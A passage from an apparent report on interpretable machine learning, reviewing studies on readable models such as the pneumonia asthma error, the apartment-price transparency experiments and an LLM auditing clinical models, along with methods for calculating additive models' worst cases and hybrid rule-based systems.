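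Holding the removed parts at their average activity is also a mild test. The researchers acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, in which the supposedly irrelevant parts take the values they had on other text. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced their main results but argued that the circuits may not reflect what the network computes. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that, in networks trained at five levels of sparsity, conclusions about the circuits depended on how the researchers extracted and compared them.

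### Ordinary networks may already be readable

The case for weight-sparse training rests on the belief that neurons in dense networks mix many unrelated concepts. For the same reason, researchers often translate a network's activity into a larger set of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each state using only a few features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that a language model's ordinary neurons gave equally sparse descriptions, and used those neurons directly to trace circuits.

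If this finding holds widely, developers may not have to give up accuracy or use hundreds of times more computation to get readable parts. An unrestricted network could keep any connections that rare cases require. But a description that uses few neurons is readable only if each neuron has a clear role, and a neuron with a clear role in common text may have a different one in unusual text. An inspector would still have to follow the dense connections between neurons to learn how several concepts act together.

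## People looking for errors in a model they can read

A readable model prevents an error only if someone reads it, notices the error and acts. Two well-known studies seem to contradict each other on whether people do this. In one, researchers found a dangerous mistake in a model of pneumonia risk by looking at its curves. In the other, people who could see how a model calculated apartment prices were worse at correcting its largest mistakes than people who could not.

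### Asthma as a protective factor

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model consisted of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

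The pattern was real. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive. Few, if any, of the asthma patients in the data went without intensive care, and none of the model's inputs recorded who received it.

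An average score could not reveal the mistake, because the patients in the test data had received the same care. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana pointed out that a model scores higher on the test data if it learns such patterns. The same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual treatment.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. The team instead chose logistic regression, a less accurate method that adds up weighted inputs on the log-odds scale.

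Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors trained a pairwise additive model on 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom died. The table gives the chance that each model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.

| Model | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise additive | Checkable | 0.858 |
| Additive | Checkable | 0.854 |
| Boosting | Opaque | 0.849 |
| Random forest | Opaque | 0.846 |
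| Logistic regression | Checkable | 0.843 |

The differences are small, but the additive models lost no accuracy on average. The original neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these data, about the same as the pairwise model.

The pairwise model had 46 single-input plots and 10 pair plots. The asthma plot showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, so a doctor could see the problem immediately and correct it by changing one term. Suppose an average patient has a log-odds risk score of −2.2, which is a 10% chance of death, and asthma contributes −0.4. The model then predicts a 7% chance of death for an otherwise average patient with asthma. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the prediction to 10%, and changing it to +0.4 raises it to 14%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not change their average risk score.

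The data contain too few patients with asthma who went without intensive care to show whether +0.4 is right, so the doctor has to supply that number from medical knowledge. Caruana also advises modellers to leave a suspect input in the model during training and edit it afterwards. If they remove it first, related inputs can absorb its effect, and a reader is less likely to recognise it there.

### What readers of curves can miss

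The asthma case shows that inspection can work, but not how often, because the researchers already knew about asthma from the 1990s rule and nobody counted the errors they missed. A more informative result is that the curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care, but had not confirmed it.

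The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, so the researchers investigated and found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently treated rates in this range as normal and entered them as zero. The model still had a curve across the gap, and the researchers were unsure what risk it should show there.

Whether such clues appear depends on the method that draws the curve. In intensive-care data that Chang and colleagues examined, someone had filled in missing values of a blood-oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the patients given that value were mostly healthier, and an EBM showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. A spline model smoothed the drop away and distorted the curve on both sides, so a reader who saw only the spline plot would have had no reason to investigate.

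Large models are even harder to check. Caruana's team also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, and did not try to examine the whole model. To read a whole model this large, they suggest sorting the terms by importance. If importance is measured by how much average accuracy falls when a term is removed, a term that matters only to a small group will be near the bottom. They also mention measuring importance by the largest contribution a term makes for any patient, which would move such a term nearer the top.

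Training in data analysis does not guarantee careful reading either. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists over-trusted and misused tools for interpreting models. One of these tools displayed additive models like Caruana's.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports controlled experiments on readability in which 3,800 people recruited online used a model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

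The model was a linear regression, the simplest kind of additive model, and it explained 82% of the variation in prices. Some participants saw a version with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half saw the number that multiplied each input (the clear condition) and half saw only the inputs and the prediction (the black-box condition). The researchers adjusted the models so that nearly all of their predictions were identical. The experiments therefore measured the effect of showing people how a model works. They did not compare a simple model with a more powerful opaque one.

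In the first experiment, 1,250 people each estimated prices for 12 apartments. Of these people, 998 had a model. For each apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own price. The other 252 had no model and gave only their own price. The last two apartments were unusual:

- Apartment 11 was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.
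- Apartment 12 was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the size of the apartment. It priced apartment 12 at $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. The value of a third bathroom surely depends on how much space it leaves for everything else, but a linear model without pair terms can't represent that interaction.

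People who saw the clear model with two inputs priced apartment 12 at $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's own price. Across both model sizes, people stayed closer to the model's price in the clear condition than in the black-box condition. The table shows approximate differences between the conditions, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the published test statistics. Positive values mean that people corrected the clear model less than the black-box model.

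| Experiment | People compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices scaled down to US levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimates before seeing the model | 802 | Not significant |
| 4. No warning, 726 square feet | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. No warning, 350 square feet | 397 | 0.35 |
| 4. With a warning, both apartments | 403 | Not significant |

These effects are modest. If answers followed a bell curve, a random person from the clear condition would stay closer to the model's price than a random person from the black-box condition about 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

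Apartment 12 had no true price, so a larger correction was better only if the model had overpriced it, as the researchers were confident it had. Apartment 11 did have a true price, and people who saw the clear model made larger errors on it than people who saw the black box, by about 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.22 in the second. People with no model were the most accurate on Apartment 11, but having a model helped on ordinary apartments.

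### Why seeing the numbers did not help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes. First, the numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Second, people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it, and their guess stayed on the screen while they chose their own price. Those who could see the numbers guessed the model's excessive price more accurately and may have kept their own price close to that guess. The others guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

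The third experiment partly removed both influences. Participants priced every apartment before they saw any model, and the two groups then corrected the model equally well. The fourth experiment had no guessing step, yet the groups differed again, so people's guesses cannot be the whole explanation.

Half of the participants in the fourth experiment saw a red message above each unusual apartment that pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The message increased corrections by about a third of a standard deviation and eliminated the disadvantage of the clear model. This supports the idea that people had overlooked the layout, although the researchers did not measure where anyone looked. Even with the message, however, people who could see the clear model's numbers did not do measurably better than people who used the black box.

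The researchers recommend asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual inputs, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. They showed warnings only for apartments that really were unusual, so their experiment does not show whether people would keep paying attention after many false alarms.

### Newer experiments

Later studies have mostly found small or uncertain benefits from showing people how a model works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who predicted demand for bicycles with a readable model had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for people with a black box. The difference was not significant, and the average error does not show how people handled unusual cases.

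Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), participants judged whether a system had correctly translated questions into database queries. More detailed explanations seemed to convince some of them that wrong answers were right, while those who saw less detail were more cautious.

Medical staff show a similar pattern. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their model compares parts of an image with parts of its training images, and can show the matches as an explanation. The average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 with its predictions and 14.3 with its explanations as well. The last improvement was not significant, and some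 participants did worse with explanations than without them, although confidence rose slightly.

Nicolson's team also measured over-reliance, where a person followed the model even though their own first estimate was better. Explanations did not significantly change how often people relied on the model appropriately. The study had ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also did not select unusual images.

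The test closest to a medical emergency took place in a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A screen showed recommended doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, along with four kinds of explanation. For two of the six patients, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low.

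The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and in 92% of unsafe cases they either said this or asked for senior help. They looked more at the screen when the advice was unsafe, but no more at the explanations. They evidently recognised a bad dose mostly from their own knowledge of the patient. Every doctor saw explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations helped.

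The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A third of the advice in the study was unsafe, but in a real hospital the share would presumably be much lower. If it were 1 in 100 and the doctors behaved the same way, about 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Staff who saw so few real errors might also become less alert to them.

### When the inspector is an AI system

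In the 1990s, the pneumonia team rejected neural networks because nobody could find out what other errors they had. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether an AI system could now find such errors without seeing inside the model.

They trained four kinds of model on records from a large stroke trial: logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees and a neural network. They then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, some had a sudden jump in predicted risk, and some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, much like the asthma error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every copy three times. It could submit invented patients and get predictions back, but it had no access to the model's parts.

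The inspector, which does not tire, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same copy of the logistic regression, one of the readable models, where the reversed effect was smallest. The inspector found every flaw planted in the neural networks, so it did not need a readable model to find flaws of this kind.

The audits produced many other reports, averaging 22.5 per audit for EBMs and 4.1 for neural networks. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test of whether the problem was large enough to matter. Most of these described small steps that were in the model, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find. A person would have to sort through them, although the planted flaw was almost always first on the list when the auditor found it.

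The instructions listed the three types of problem to look for, and a simple program written to detect them found all 24 flaws. The planted subgroups each contained 6% to 13% of patients, so they were much more common than the combination in the example of two warning signs. The result is good evidence that opaque models can be inspected for broad errors, but weak evidence about rare combinations.

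Opaque models remain harder to repair. An expert can delete or redraw one term of an additive model, while a neural network usually needs retraining or an added correction, followed by another inspection. But repairing neural networks by hand may be getting easier. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight participants each corrected two prepared errors by adjusting the strength of individual parts of a neural network. One of them fixed the first error without having identified its cause.

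### Inspecting a model and judging a prediction

The two findings are compatible because the people and their tasks differed. The pneumonia researchers examined a whole model before anyone used it, looking for curves that made no sense, and they had medical advice and as much time as they needed. The participants in the apartment experiments were lay people who judged one prediction at a time, and their task was to estimate a price.

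The errors also differed. Asthma had its own curve, which pointed in the wrong direction. The apartment model had no such obvious fault, since $350,000 per bathroom may be reasonable for most apartments in an expensive district. Its mistake appeared only when a small apartment had three bathrooms. To find it, a reader had to think of that combination and add up the terms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors did exactly this. They saw from the model's numbers that it overvalued bathrooms, and used this to invent apartment 12. The same numbers thus helped researchers find the error at their desks and failed to help participants correct it. (An algorithm can search for such combinations more thoroughly.)

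Expertise alone does not seem to make it as easy to judge a model from individual cases as from reading the whole model. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), clinicians compared two models of prostate cancer on 36 patients. They chose the model with constraints based on medical knowledge only 47.7% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Experts can hold firm views about how a risk factor should behave and still be unable to tell which model respects those views by looking at individual patients. None of these studies gave the same people both tasks, so their results do not separate the effect of expertise from the effect of seeing the whole model.

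Oversight in an emergency resembles the apartment task more than the pneumonia study. A doctor or flood engineer must accept or reject one prediction quickly, in a case that may be unlike any they have seen. They know far more about their field than the apartment participants knew about property, and the simulated ward results suggest that this knowledge lets them catch most gross errors. But Festor and colleagues put their doctors under no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. A moderately wrong dose for a patient with two rare conditions would be harder to recognise.

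Readability is therefore most useful before an emergency, when experts can still question each term and try out combinations of inputs. During the emergency, a warning about unusual inputs may help more than seeing how the model works. The warning system has to check inputs in combination, because one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet are each ordinary separately but unusual together.

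## Calculating the worst case of an additive model

The researchers in the apartment study found the three-bathroom case by working out what their model would get wrong. A computer can search every combination of an additive model's inputs for such cases. This is the best argument for using checkable models in extreme conditions. An additive model may be less accurate there, but its owners can calculate its highest and lowest possible outputs, and see which inputs produce them, before anyone relies on it. A hospital might prefer a dosing model that is slightly worse on average if it knows the largest dose the model can recommend.

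### Why 200 look-ups are enough

Suppose an additive model has 20 inputs, and the curve for each input is a table of 10 values, one for each range (or bin) of the input. There are 10²⁰ possible combinations of bins. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years to try them all.

The additive form makes this unnecessary. Changing one input alters only that input's own term, so its best value is the same whatever the other inputs are. Therefore

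max [f₁(x₁) + … + f₂₀(x₂₀)] = max f₁(x₁) + … + max f₂₀(x₂₀)

The computer finds the model's maximum output by adding the largest of the 10 values in each of 20 tables, which takes 200 look-ups. The same look-ups give the minimum. If the model converts the sum into a probability, the same inputs still give the extremes, because a higher sum means a higher probability.

The worst case is harder to calculate when the curves are themselves neural networks. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that several tasks that depend on each curve's highest or lowest value are easy when every input has a short list of possible values, but can become intractable when the inputs are continuous and the curves are neural networks. Plotting such a curve at sample points can miss a narrow dip, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026)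 illustrates how a missed dip can be deep enough to reverse a decision. The paper instead uses a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network over a whole range of inputs. The verifier checks whether the curve stays above a given value, and each check halves the interval that contains the minimum. Ten checks narrow the interval about a thousandfold.

### What pair terms change

Maximising each term separately fails when two terms share an input. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three binary inputs, where the first and third stay at 1 and only the second varies.

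| Second input | Term for inputs 1 and 2 | Term for inputs 2 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is always 1, but adding the terms' separate minima gives −4 and adding their separate maxima gives 6, because each calculation sets the second input to 0 in one term and 1 in the other. The results are still valid bounds, but they can be far too wide.

Whether an exact search is easy depends on which inputs share terms. Imagine a diagram with a dot for each input and a line between any two inputs that have a pair term. If the lines form a tree, meaning that they contain no loops, the search works inward from the ends:

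1. Choose an input with only one line. For each of its neighbour's 10 values, find the value of the chosen input that gives the highest total for its own curve and the pair term.
2. Add these 10 totals to the neighbour's curve, and delete the chosen input.
3. Repeat until one input is left, and take the highest value in its table.

Each deletion involves 100 combinations, so 20 inputs need about 1,900. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (Peyrard, Cros and colleagues, 2015) reviews this method, called variable elimination. It also works when the lines form loops, but deleting an input with several neighbours then requires a single table for all of those neighbours. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of inputs but exponentially with the treewidth, a measure of how densely the lines connect them.

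| Pair terms among 20 inputs | Most combinations in any one step |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 19 pairs in a tree | 100 |
| 20 pairs in a ring | 1,000 |
| 31 pairs in a 4-by-5 grid | 100,000 |
| All 190 pairs | 10²⁰ |

A typical EBM is therefore still easy to search. According to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023), EBMs then included the 10 highest-ranked pairs by default. No matter which inputs those pairs share, no step of the search has to cover more than five inputs at once, which is 100,000 combinations if each input has 10 bins.

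The worst case is harder to calculate for the spline model that did well in the cut regions, because that model included every pair. In general the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) covers the related task of summing over all combinations. It proves, under two technical assumptions, that low treewidth is the only restriction on the pattern of lines that guarantees a fast calculation.

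It may still be practical to calculate the worst case for particular models. *GAM Coach* (2023) uses general-purpose optimisation software on EBMs with pair terms to find small changes to a person's inputs that would reverse a decision. An owner who needs only a safe upper limit can add up the maximum of each of the 190 pair tables and 20 curves, which takes 19,200 look-ups. This limit may be higher than the true worst case.

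### Distance from a trusted model

A maximum output is hard to judge without some idea of what the output should be. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore compare a new model f with a reference model f₀ that people already trust. Their measure is the maximum deviation,

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

where D is the difference between two outputs, such as two predicted probabilities. The reference could be a credit score that lenders have used for decades, a set of rules that engineers have reviewed, or the approved version of a medical device.

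C is the certification set, the set of inputs that the search covers. It should include every input the model might receive, however improbable, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues drew a box around each test record and widened the boxes until they covered every possible input.

The reference model in these experiments was a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups by a series of questions and gives each group one output. With this reference, how much anyone can calculate depends on the new model.

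| New model | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Compare the two outputs wherever a group in one tree overlaps a group in the other | Exact |
| Additive model | Find the highest and lowest sum within each group of the reference tree | Exact |
| Ensemble of trees | Search for overlapping groups, one from each tree | Upper and lower bounds that tighten with time |
| Other opaque model | Try inputs and keep the largest difference | A lower bound only, unless the model is known to be smooth |

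If the reference is a tree with eight groups, finding an additive model's worst case takes only 16 separate maximisations or minimisations for each box. If the reference is also additive on the same scale, the difference between the models is additive, so one maximum and one minimum are enough.

Wei and colleagues left methods tailored to neural networks for future work. Existing verifiers mostly compared one network's output with a fixed value, in a small region around one input.

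### What the largest deviations revealed

The first case study used the US census data on who earns more than $50,000 a year. The new model was an EBM without pair terms. For married, highly educated people with large capital gains, the reference tree gave a 99.6% chance of a high income. The EBM's prediction differed most from the tree's for an invented person in this group who was 17 to 23 years old, did unpaid work for no more than 20 hours a week, and reported a capital loss of $1,598 to $1,759.

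Capital loss contributed most to the disagreement. The EBM's curve dipped in exactly that range, which is odd because people who report capital losses usually have high incomes. Wei and colleagues suggest that the dip may be an artefact that needs investigation. The calculation located the dip directly, though a careful reader of the plots could also have seen it.

The second study used US mortgage applications from 2018 and found two disagreements between the tree and the EBM. In one, the tree gave applicants a low chance of approval if their debt payments exceeded 52% of their income, but the EBM gave some of them a much higher chance because they had requested preapproval. A lending expert might well prefer the tree's prediction.

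In the other disagreement, the tree gave a whole group of applicants the same 65% chance. The EBM gave a much lower chance to those in the group who had low incomes, cheap properties and loans as large as the property's value. The expert might conclude that the EBM was right and the tree too crude. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate rather than proof of danger.

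For both EBMs and logistic regression, the maximum deviation rose when the search went beyond the test records, so ordinary testing would have missed the largest deviations. For random forests on the census data, the calculated upper bound fell as the number of trees grew, so useful bounds are possible for some opaque models too.

The search can also return unrealistic or impossible inputs. On a third dataset, of personal loans, it returned applicants with an annual income of $100 and debt payments of 999% of income. Some worst cases in the census data were impossible, such as a female husband. When searching for a maximum, an analyst can exclude an impossible pair of values by adding a pair table that assigns it minus infinity. But each such table adds a line to the diagram of inputs, which can make the search harder.

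### Guarantees for models with interactions

The EBMs in these studies had no pair terms, although models that predict numbers often need them for accuracy. Refaeli and colleagues extended a different guarantee to additive neural networks whose terms can include several inputs. They look for the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a single yes-or-no prediction will stay the same however the other inputs vary within a stated range.

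For one heart patient, five of the 13 inputs, including the type of chest pain and the resting heart trace, were enough to guarantee a prediction of no disease. A simpler method, which removes one input at a time and checks whether the rest are still sufficient, returned eight inputs.

To find the smallest set, the computer must search through candidate sets and, for each one, consider all possible values of the other inputs. In a purely additive network, the number of verifier calls grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears once terms can include more than one input, even if there is a fixed limit on the number of inputs per term. The problem is then as hard as for an unrestricted network and, under standard assumptions, needs exponentially many calls in the worst case. The theorem does not specify the limit, so it does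 not show that pairs alone make the problem this hard.

They offer two ways around this result. One is to let each term use its own value for a shared input, as in the calculation that gave −4 instead of 1. The resulting guarantee is valid but may require fixing more inputs than necessary.

The other way is to build the model so that inputs with shared terms form small, separate groups. If 20 inputs with 10 values each form five groups of four, there are only 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 combinations to check. This condition is stricter than requiring the pairs to form a tree, because a chain that links all 20 inputs is a tree but counts as one group of 20.

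For continuous inputs, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each term, and each choice of which of its inputs may vary, a verifier calculates bounds on how far the term could push the score towards the opposite answer.
2. An optimisation program finds the smallest set of fixed inputs for which these pushes cannot add up to a change of answer. It does this once with the pessimistic bounds and once with the optimistic ones.
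3. If both sets are the same size, the algorithm returns the pessimistic one. Otherwise it halves the uncertain intervals and repeats step 2.

On nine datasets with 8 to 30 inputs, the average time per prediction ranged from 26 seconds to 15 minutes for networks with every pair of inputs. On California house prices, adding all the pairs raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9% and the average time from 6 to 72 seconds.

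The calculation soon became impractical as terms grew larger. The table shows results for networks with separate groups, trained on bicycle rental data, with a time limit of about an hour per prediction.

| Most inputs in one term | Largest group | Accuracy | Average time | Predictions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 91.6% | 4 minutes | Nearly all |
| 3 | 5 | 91.8% | 15 minutes | Nearly all |
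| 4 | 6 | 93.0% | 58 minutes | 31.8% |

The last average covers only the solved predictions, which were probably easier. The most accurate network, which could represent joint effects of four inputs, was the one the method usually failed to certify.

Most of the experiments also let numerical inputs vary by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far from extreme. When Refaeli and colleagues let the numerical inputs in the heart data vary over their whole range in the training data, the average share of inputs that had to stay fixed rose from 29% to 61%, though the method still solved 60 of 61 cases. The guarantee is only that the model's answer would stay the same, not that it is correct.

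### A small deviation can hide a large error

The same problem affects the maximum deviation. For any input, the model's error can be as large as

deviation from the reference + error of the reference

The calculation limits only the first part. In rare conditions the second part may be larger, because the people who approved the reference may also have seen few such cases.

For example, suppose the trusted reference adds 10 for each of the two warning signs described at the beginning and has no interaction between them.

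| Signs present | True harm | Reference | Additive model | Deviation | Additive model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Exactly one | 10 | 10 | 10.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Both | 30 | 20 | 20.975 | 0.975 | 9.025 |

The additive model always differs from the reference by less than 1, but it underestimates the joint case by 9. A model that predicted all three values correctly would have a maximum deviation of 10, so anyone who chose the model with the smaller maximum deviation would choose the less accurate one. An expert who investigated the deviation of 10, as Wei and colleagues recommend, might discover that the reference was wrong.

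The missing interaction cannot be detected from the additive model alone. If each sign really added 10.5 with no interaction, training would produce the same two effects and a constant that differed by only 0.025. Any calculation from the fitted model alone would therefore give practically the same answer in both situations, although the model would be almost exactly right in one and badly wrong in the other. Better algorithms and more careful human inspection of the model cannot solve this.

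A known maximum is most useful when the danger is an output that is too high, such as an excessive dose. For floods and heatwaves, models more often predict values that are too low, and a low maximum may itself be the problem. For example, the highest flow the Swiss LSTM could predict was less than half the highest flow in its training data. That limit was also easy to calculate, so additive models are not the only ones whose limits can be calculated. For boosted trees, adding the largest output of each tree gives a quick upper limit, though often a loose one.

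### Evidence for the joint condition

The owners know the model's output when the conditions coincide, but to know its error they also need evidence of what really happens, and the most direct source is records. With the noise assumed earlier, 100 cases with both signs would easily reveal an underestimate of 9, but finding that many by random sampling would take about 40,000 records. Searching for them deliberately takes less work, for example by asking many hospitals for records of patients with both signs.

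The worst-case calculation can help decide which combinations of inputs to look for, but the combination that gives the overall maximum is usually too rare to be a good choice. If each of 20 inputs is independently in its worst bin 5% of the time, all 20 are in their worst bins together in about one in 10²⁶ cases.

A more realistic calculation allows at most three inputs to be unusual at once. The analyst adds up each curve's highest value among its common bins, works out how much each input's unusual bins could raise that total, and adds the three largest increases. This is still quick for an additive model, and it identifies one of the 1,140 possible sets of three inputs for further study. But because it ranks sets by the model's curves, it can miss a set that is dangerous only because of an interaction the model lacks. Experts therefore need to add combinations they suspect are dangerous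 for other reasons.

If the joint condition has never occurred, the analyst can use a simulator instead of records, making paired runs as for the coastal drains and comparing the second difference with the model's. The simulator has to represent how the causes interact. A simulator that let drains empty freely into a high sea would agree with the additive model, and neither would predict the flood.

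## Pairing a checkable model with an opaque one

A designer can also use a checkable model and an opaque one together. In routing, readable rules decide the cases they can and pass the rest to an opaque model, much as the hybrid driving planners switched between rules and a learned planner. In copying, a readable model learns to imitate an opaque one. Both methods can preserve most of the opaque model's average accuracy, but the average can again hide how they perform in rare cases.

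### Rules that can pass a case on

*Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) pairs an opaque model with a decision list, a series of if-then rules that a computer checks in order. The first rule that fits a case decides it, and the opaque model decides the cases that no rule fits. In one list for breast X-rays, the first rule classifies a mass as benign if it is round and has a well-defined edge. Three such rules decided 63% of the test cases, and a neural network decided the rest. The combined accuracy was 79%, within one percentage point of the network's accuracy alone.

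The algorithm builds a list as follows:

1. It considers every candidate rule that would decide at least a minimum share of the training records.
2. It picks the rule with the lowest error rate on the records it would decide.
3. It sets those records aside and repeats the search on the rest, until the rules cover a chosen share of the data.

Frost and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the algorithm's list cannot be much worse than the best possible one. Suppose the best list has k rules, covers a share c of the training records and gets a share b of those wrong. The algorithm's list then has at most 4k rules, covers at least c/2 of the records and gets at most 4b of those wrong. For example, if five rules could decide 80% of cases and get 2% of those wrong, the algorithm's list would have at most 20 rules, decide at least 40% of cases and get at most 8% of those wrong.

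The limit on errors comes from an averaging argument. The algorithm stops once it has covered half as many records as the best list does, so until then at least half of the best list's records remain. Rules from the best list that have become too small to use account for at most a quarter of its records. Its other rules therefore still cover at least a quarter, and they make no more mistakes than the whole list did, so their average error rate is at most 4b. The algorithm always picks the rule with the lowest error rate, so the rule it picks does no worse than that average.

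The team tested the method on 13 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They used as many rules as they could without raising the error on held-out data by more than half a percentage point. That limit largely explains why the median loss of accuracy was only 0.2 points, so the share of cases the rules decided is more informative. This share had a median of 80.1% and a mean of 68.6%, and it ranged from 12% for heart disease to 99.9% for the COMPAS data on reoffending. The rules also became less accurate as they covered more cases.

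### The cases that the rules leave over

Researchers call the share of cases that the readable part decides the model's transparency. If rules decide 800 of 1,000 cases but fit none of the 50 hardest, transparency is 80%, even though the opaque part decides all 50.

| Cases | Number | Decided by rules | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Others | 950 | 800 | 84% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

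If the rules handle 800 cases and get 2% of them wrong, they make 16 errors. If the opaque model handles another 200 and gets 15% of them wrong, it makes 30 errors, about two-thirds of the total.

The two warning signs show how this can happen. Suppose the task is to predict whether harm will exceed 25, which happens only when both signs are present. Of 10,000 records, 9,500 lack the first sign, so the rule "no first sign, no severe harm" classifies them all correctly. A similar rule for the second sign covers another 475. A rule for the remaining 25 records, which have both signs, would be easy to write, but it would cover only 0.25% of the records, and the lowest minimum coverage that Frost's team tried was 1%. Transparency is therefore 99.75% overall but zero when both signs are present. A designer who knows about this combination could add the missing rule by hand.

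It may be worse if a rule decides a rare case that should have gone to the opaque model. A rule uses only the inputs it contains. If it covers 9,000 patients and gets 20 wrong, its error rate of about 0.2% looks excellent, even if those 20 are all the covered patients with some rare combination of conditions. The guarantee limits only the average error rate. The opaque model might have learned how those conditions interact, but it never receives these patients.

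Designers can train the opaque model for the cases that the checkable model leaves undecided. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, fitted the rules first, then gave the leftover cases extra weight when training the opaque model. Moderate weights usually improved accuracy on those cases, by as much as 2.27 percentage points. When the rules covered nearly every case, heavy weights sometimes made the opaque model overfit the few that remained.

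Routing can also go from the opaque model to the checkable one. In *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025), readable rules correct an opaque model's low-confidence medical predictions. This arrangement misses any error the opaque model makes with high confidence.

### Who gets a readable decision

The leftover cases may also come mostly from particular groups of people. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reprint a three-rule hybrid model for the COMPAS data. Two of the rules apply only to defendants aged 30 or over, and the third only to those aged 24 to 30. An opaque random forest therefore decides every case with a defendant under 24.

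The gap between groups is the highest share of cases that the rules decide in any group minus the lowest. If the rules decide 70% of cases for the oldest group and 10% for the youngest, the gap is 0.6.

The researchers measured gaps by age, gender and race in the share of cases the rules decided, using COMPAS, the Adult income data and a larger US census dataset on employment. Equally accurate hybrids can route people differently, so they retrained four kinds of hybrid on 1,000 resampled versions of each training set and kept the models whose accuracy was within about 1% of a reference model's. Nearly every setting had substantial gaps. Some were close to 1, meaning the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. The gaps were usually largest when the rules decided between 25% and 75% of all cases. In one kind of hybrid trained on COMPAS, the rules generally decided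 a smaller share of cases for African-American defendants than for other groups.

The researchers changed two of the methods to reject any rule list with a gap above 0.05 on the training data. Gaps on the test data fell sharply, while accuracy hardly changed and the lists became only slightly longer. This fits Rudin's argument that there are often many models with nearly equal accuracy, since the search could find a fairer one among them.

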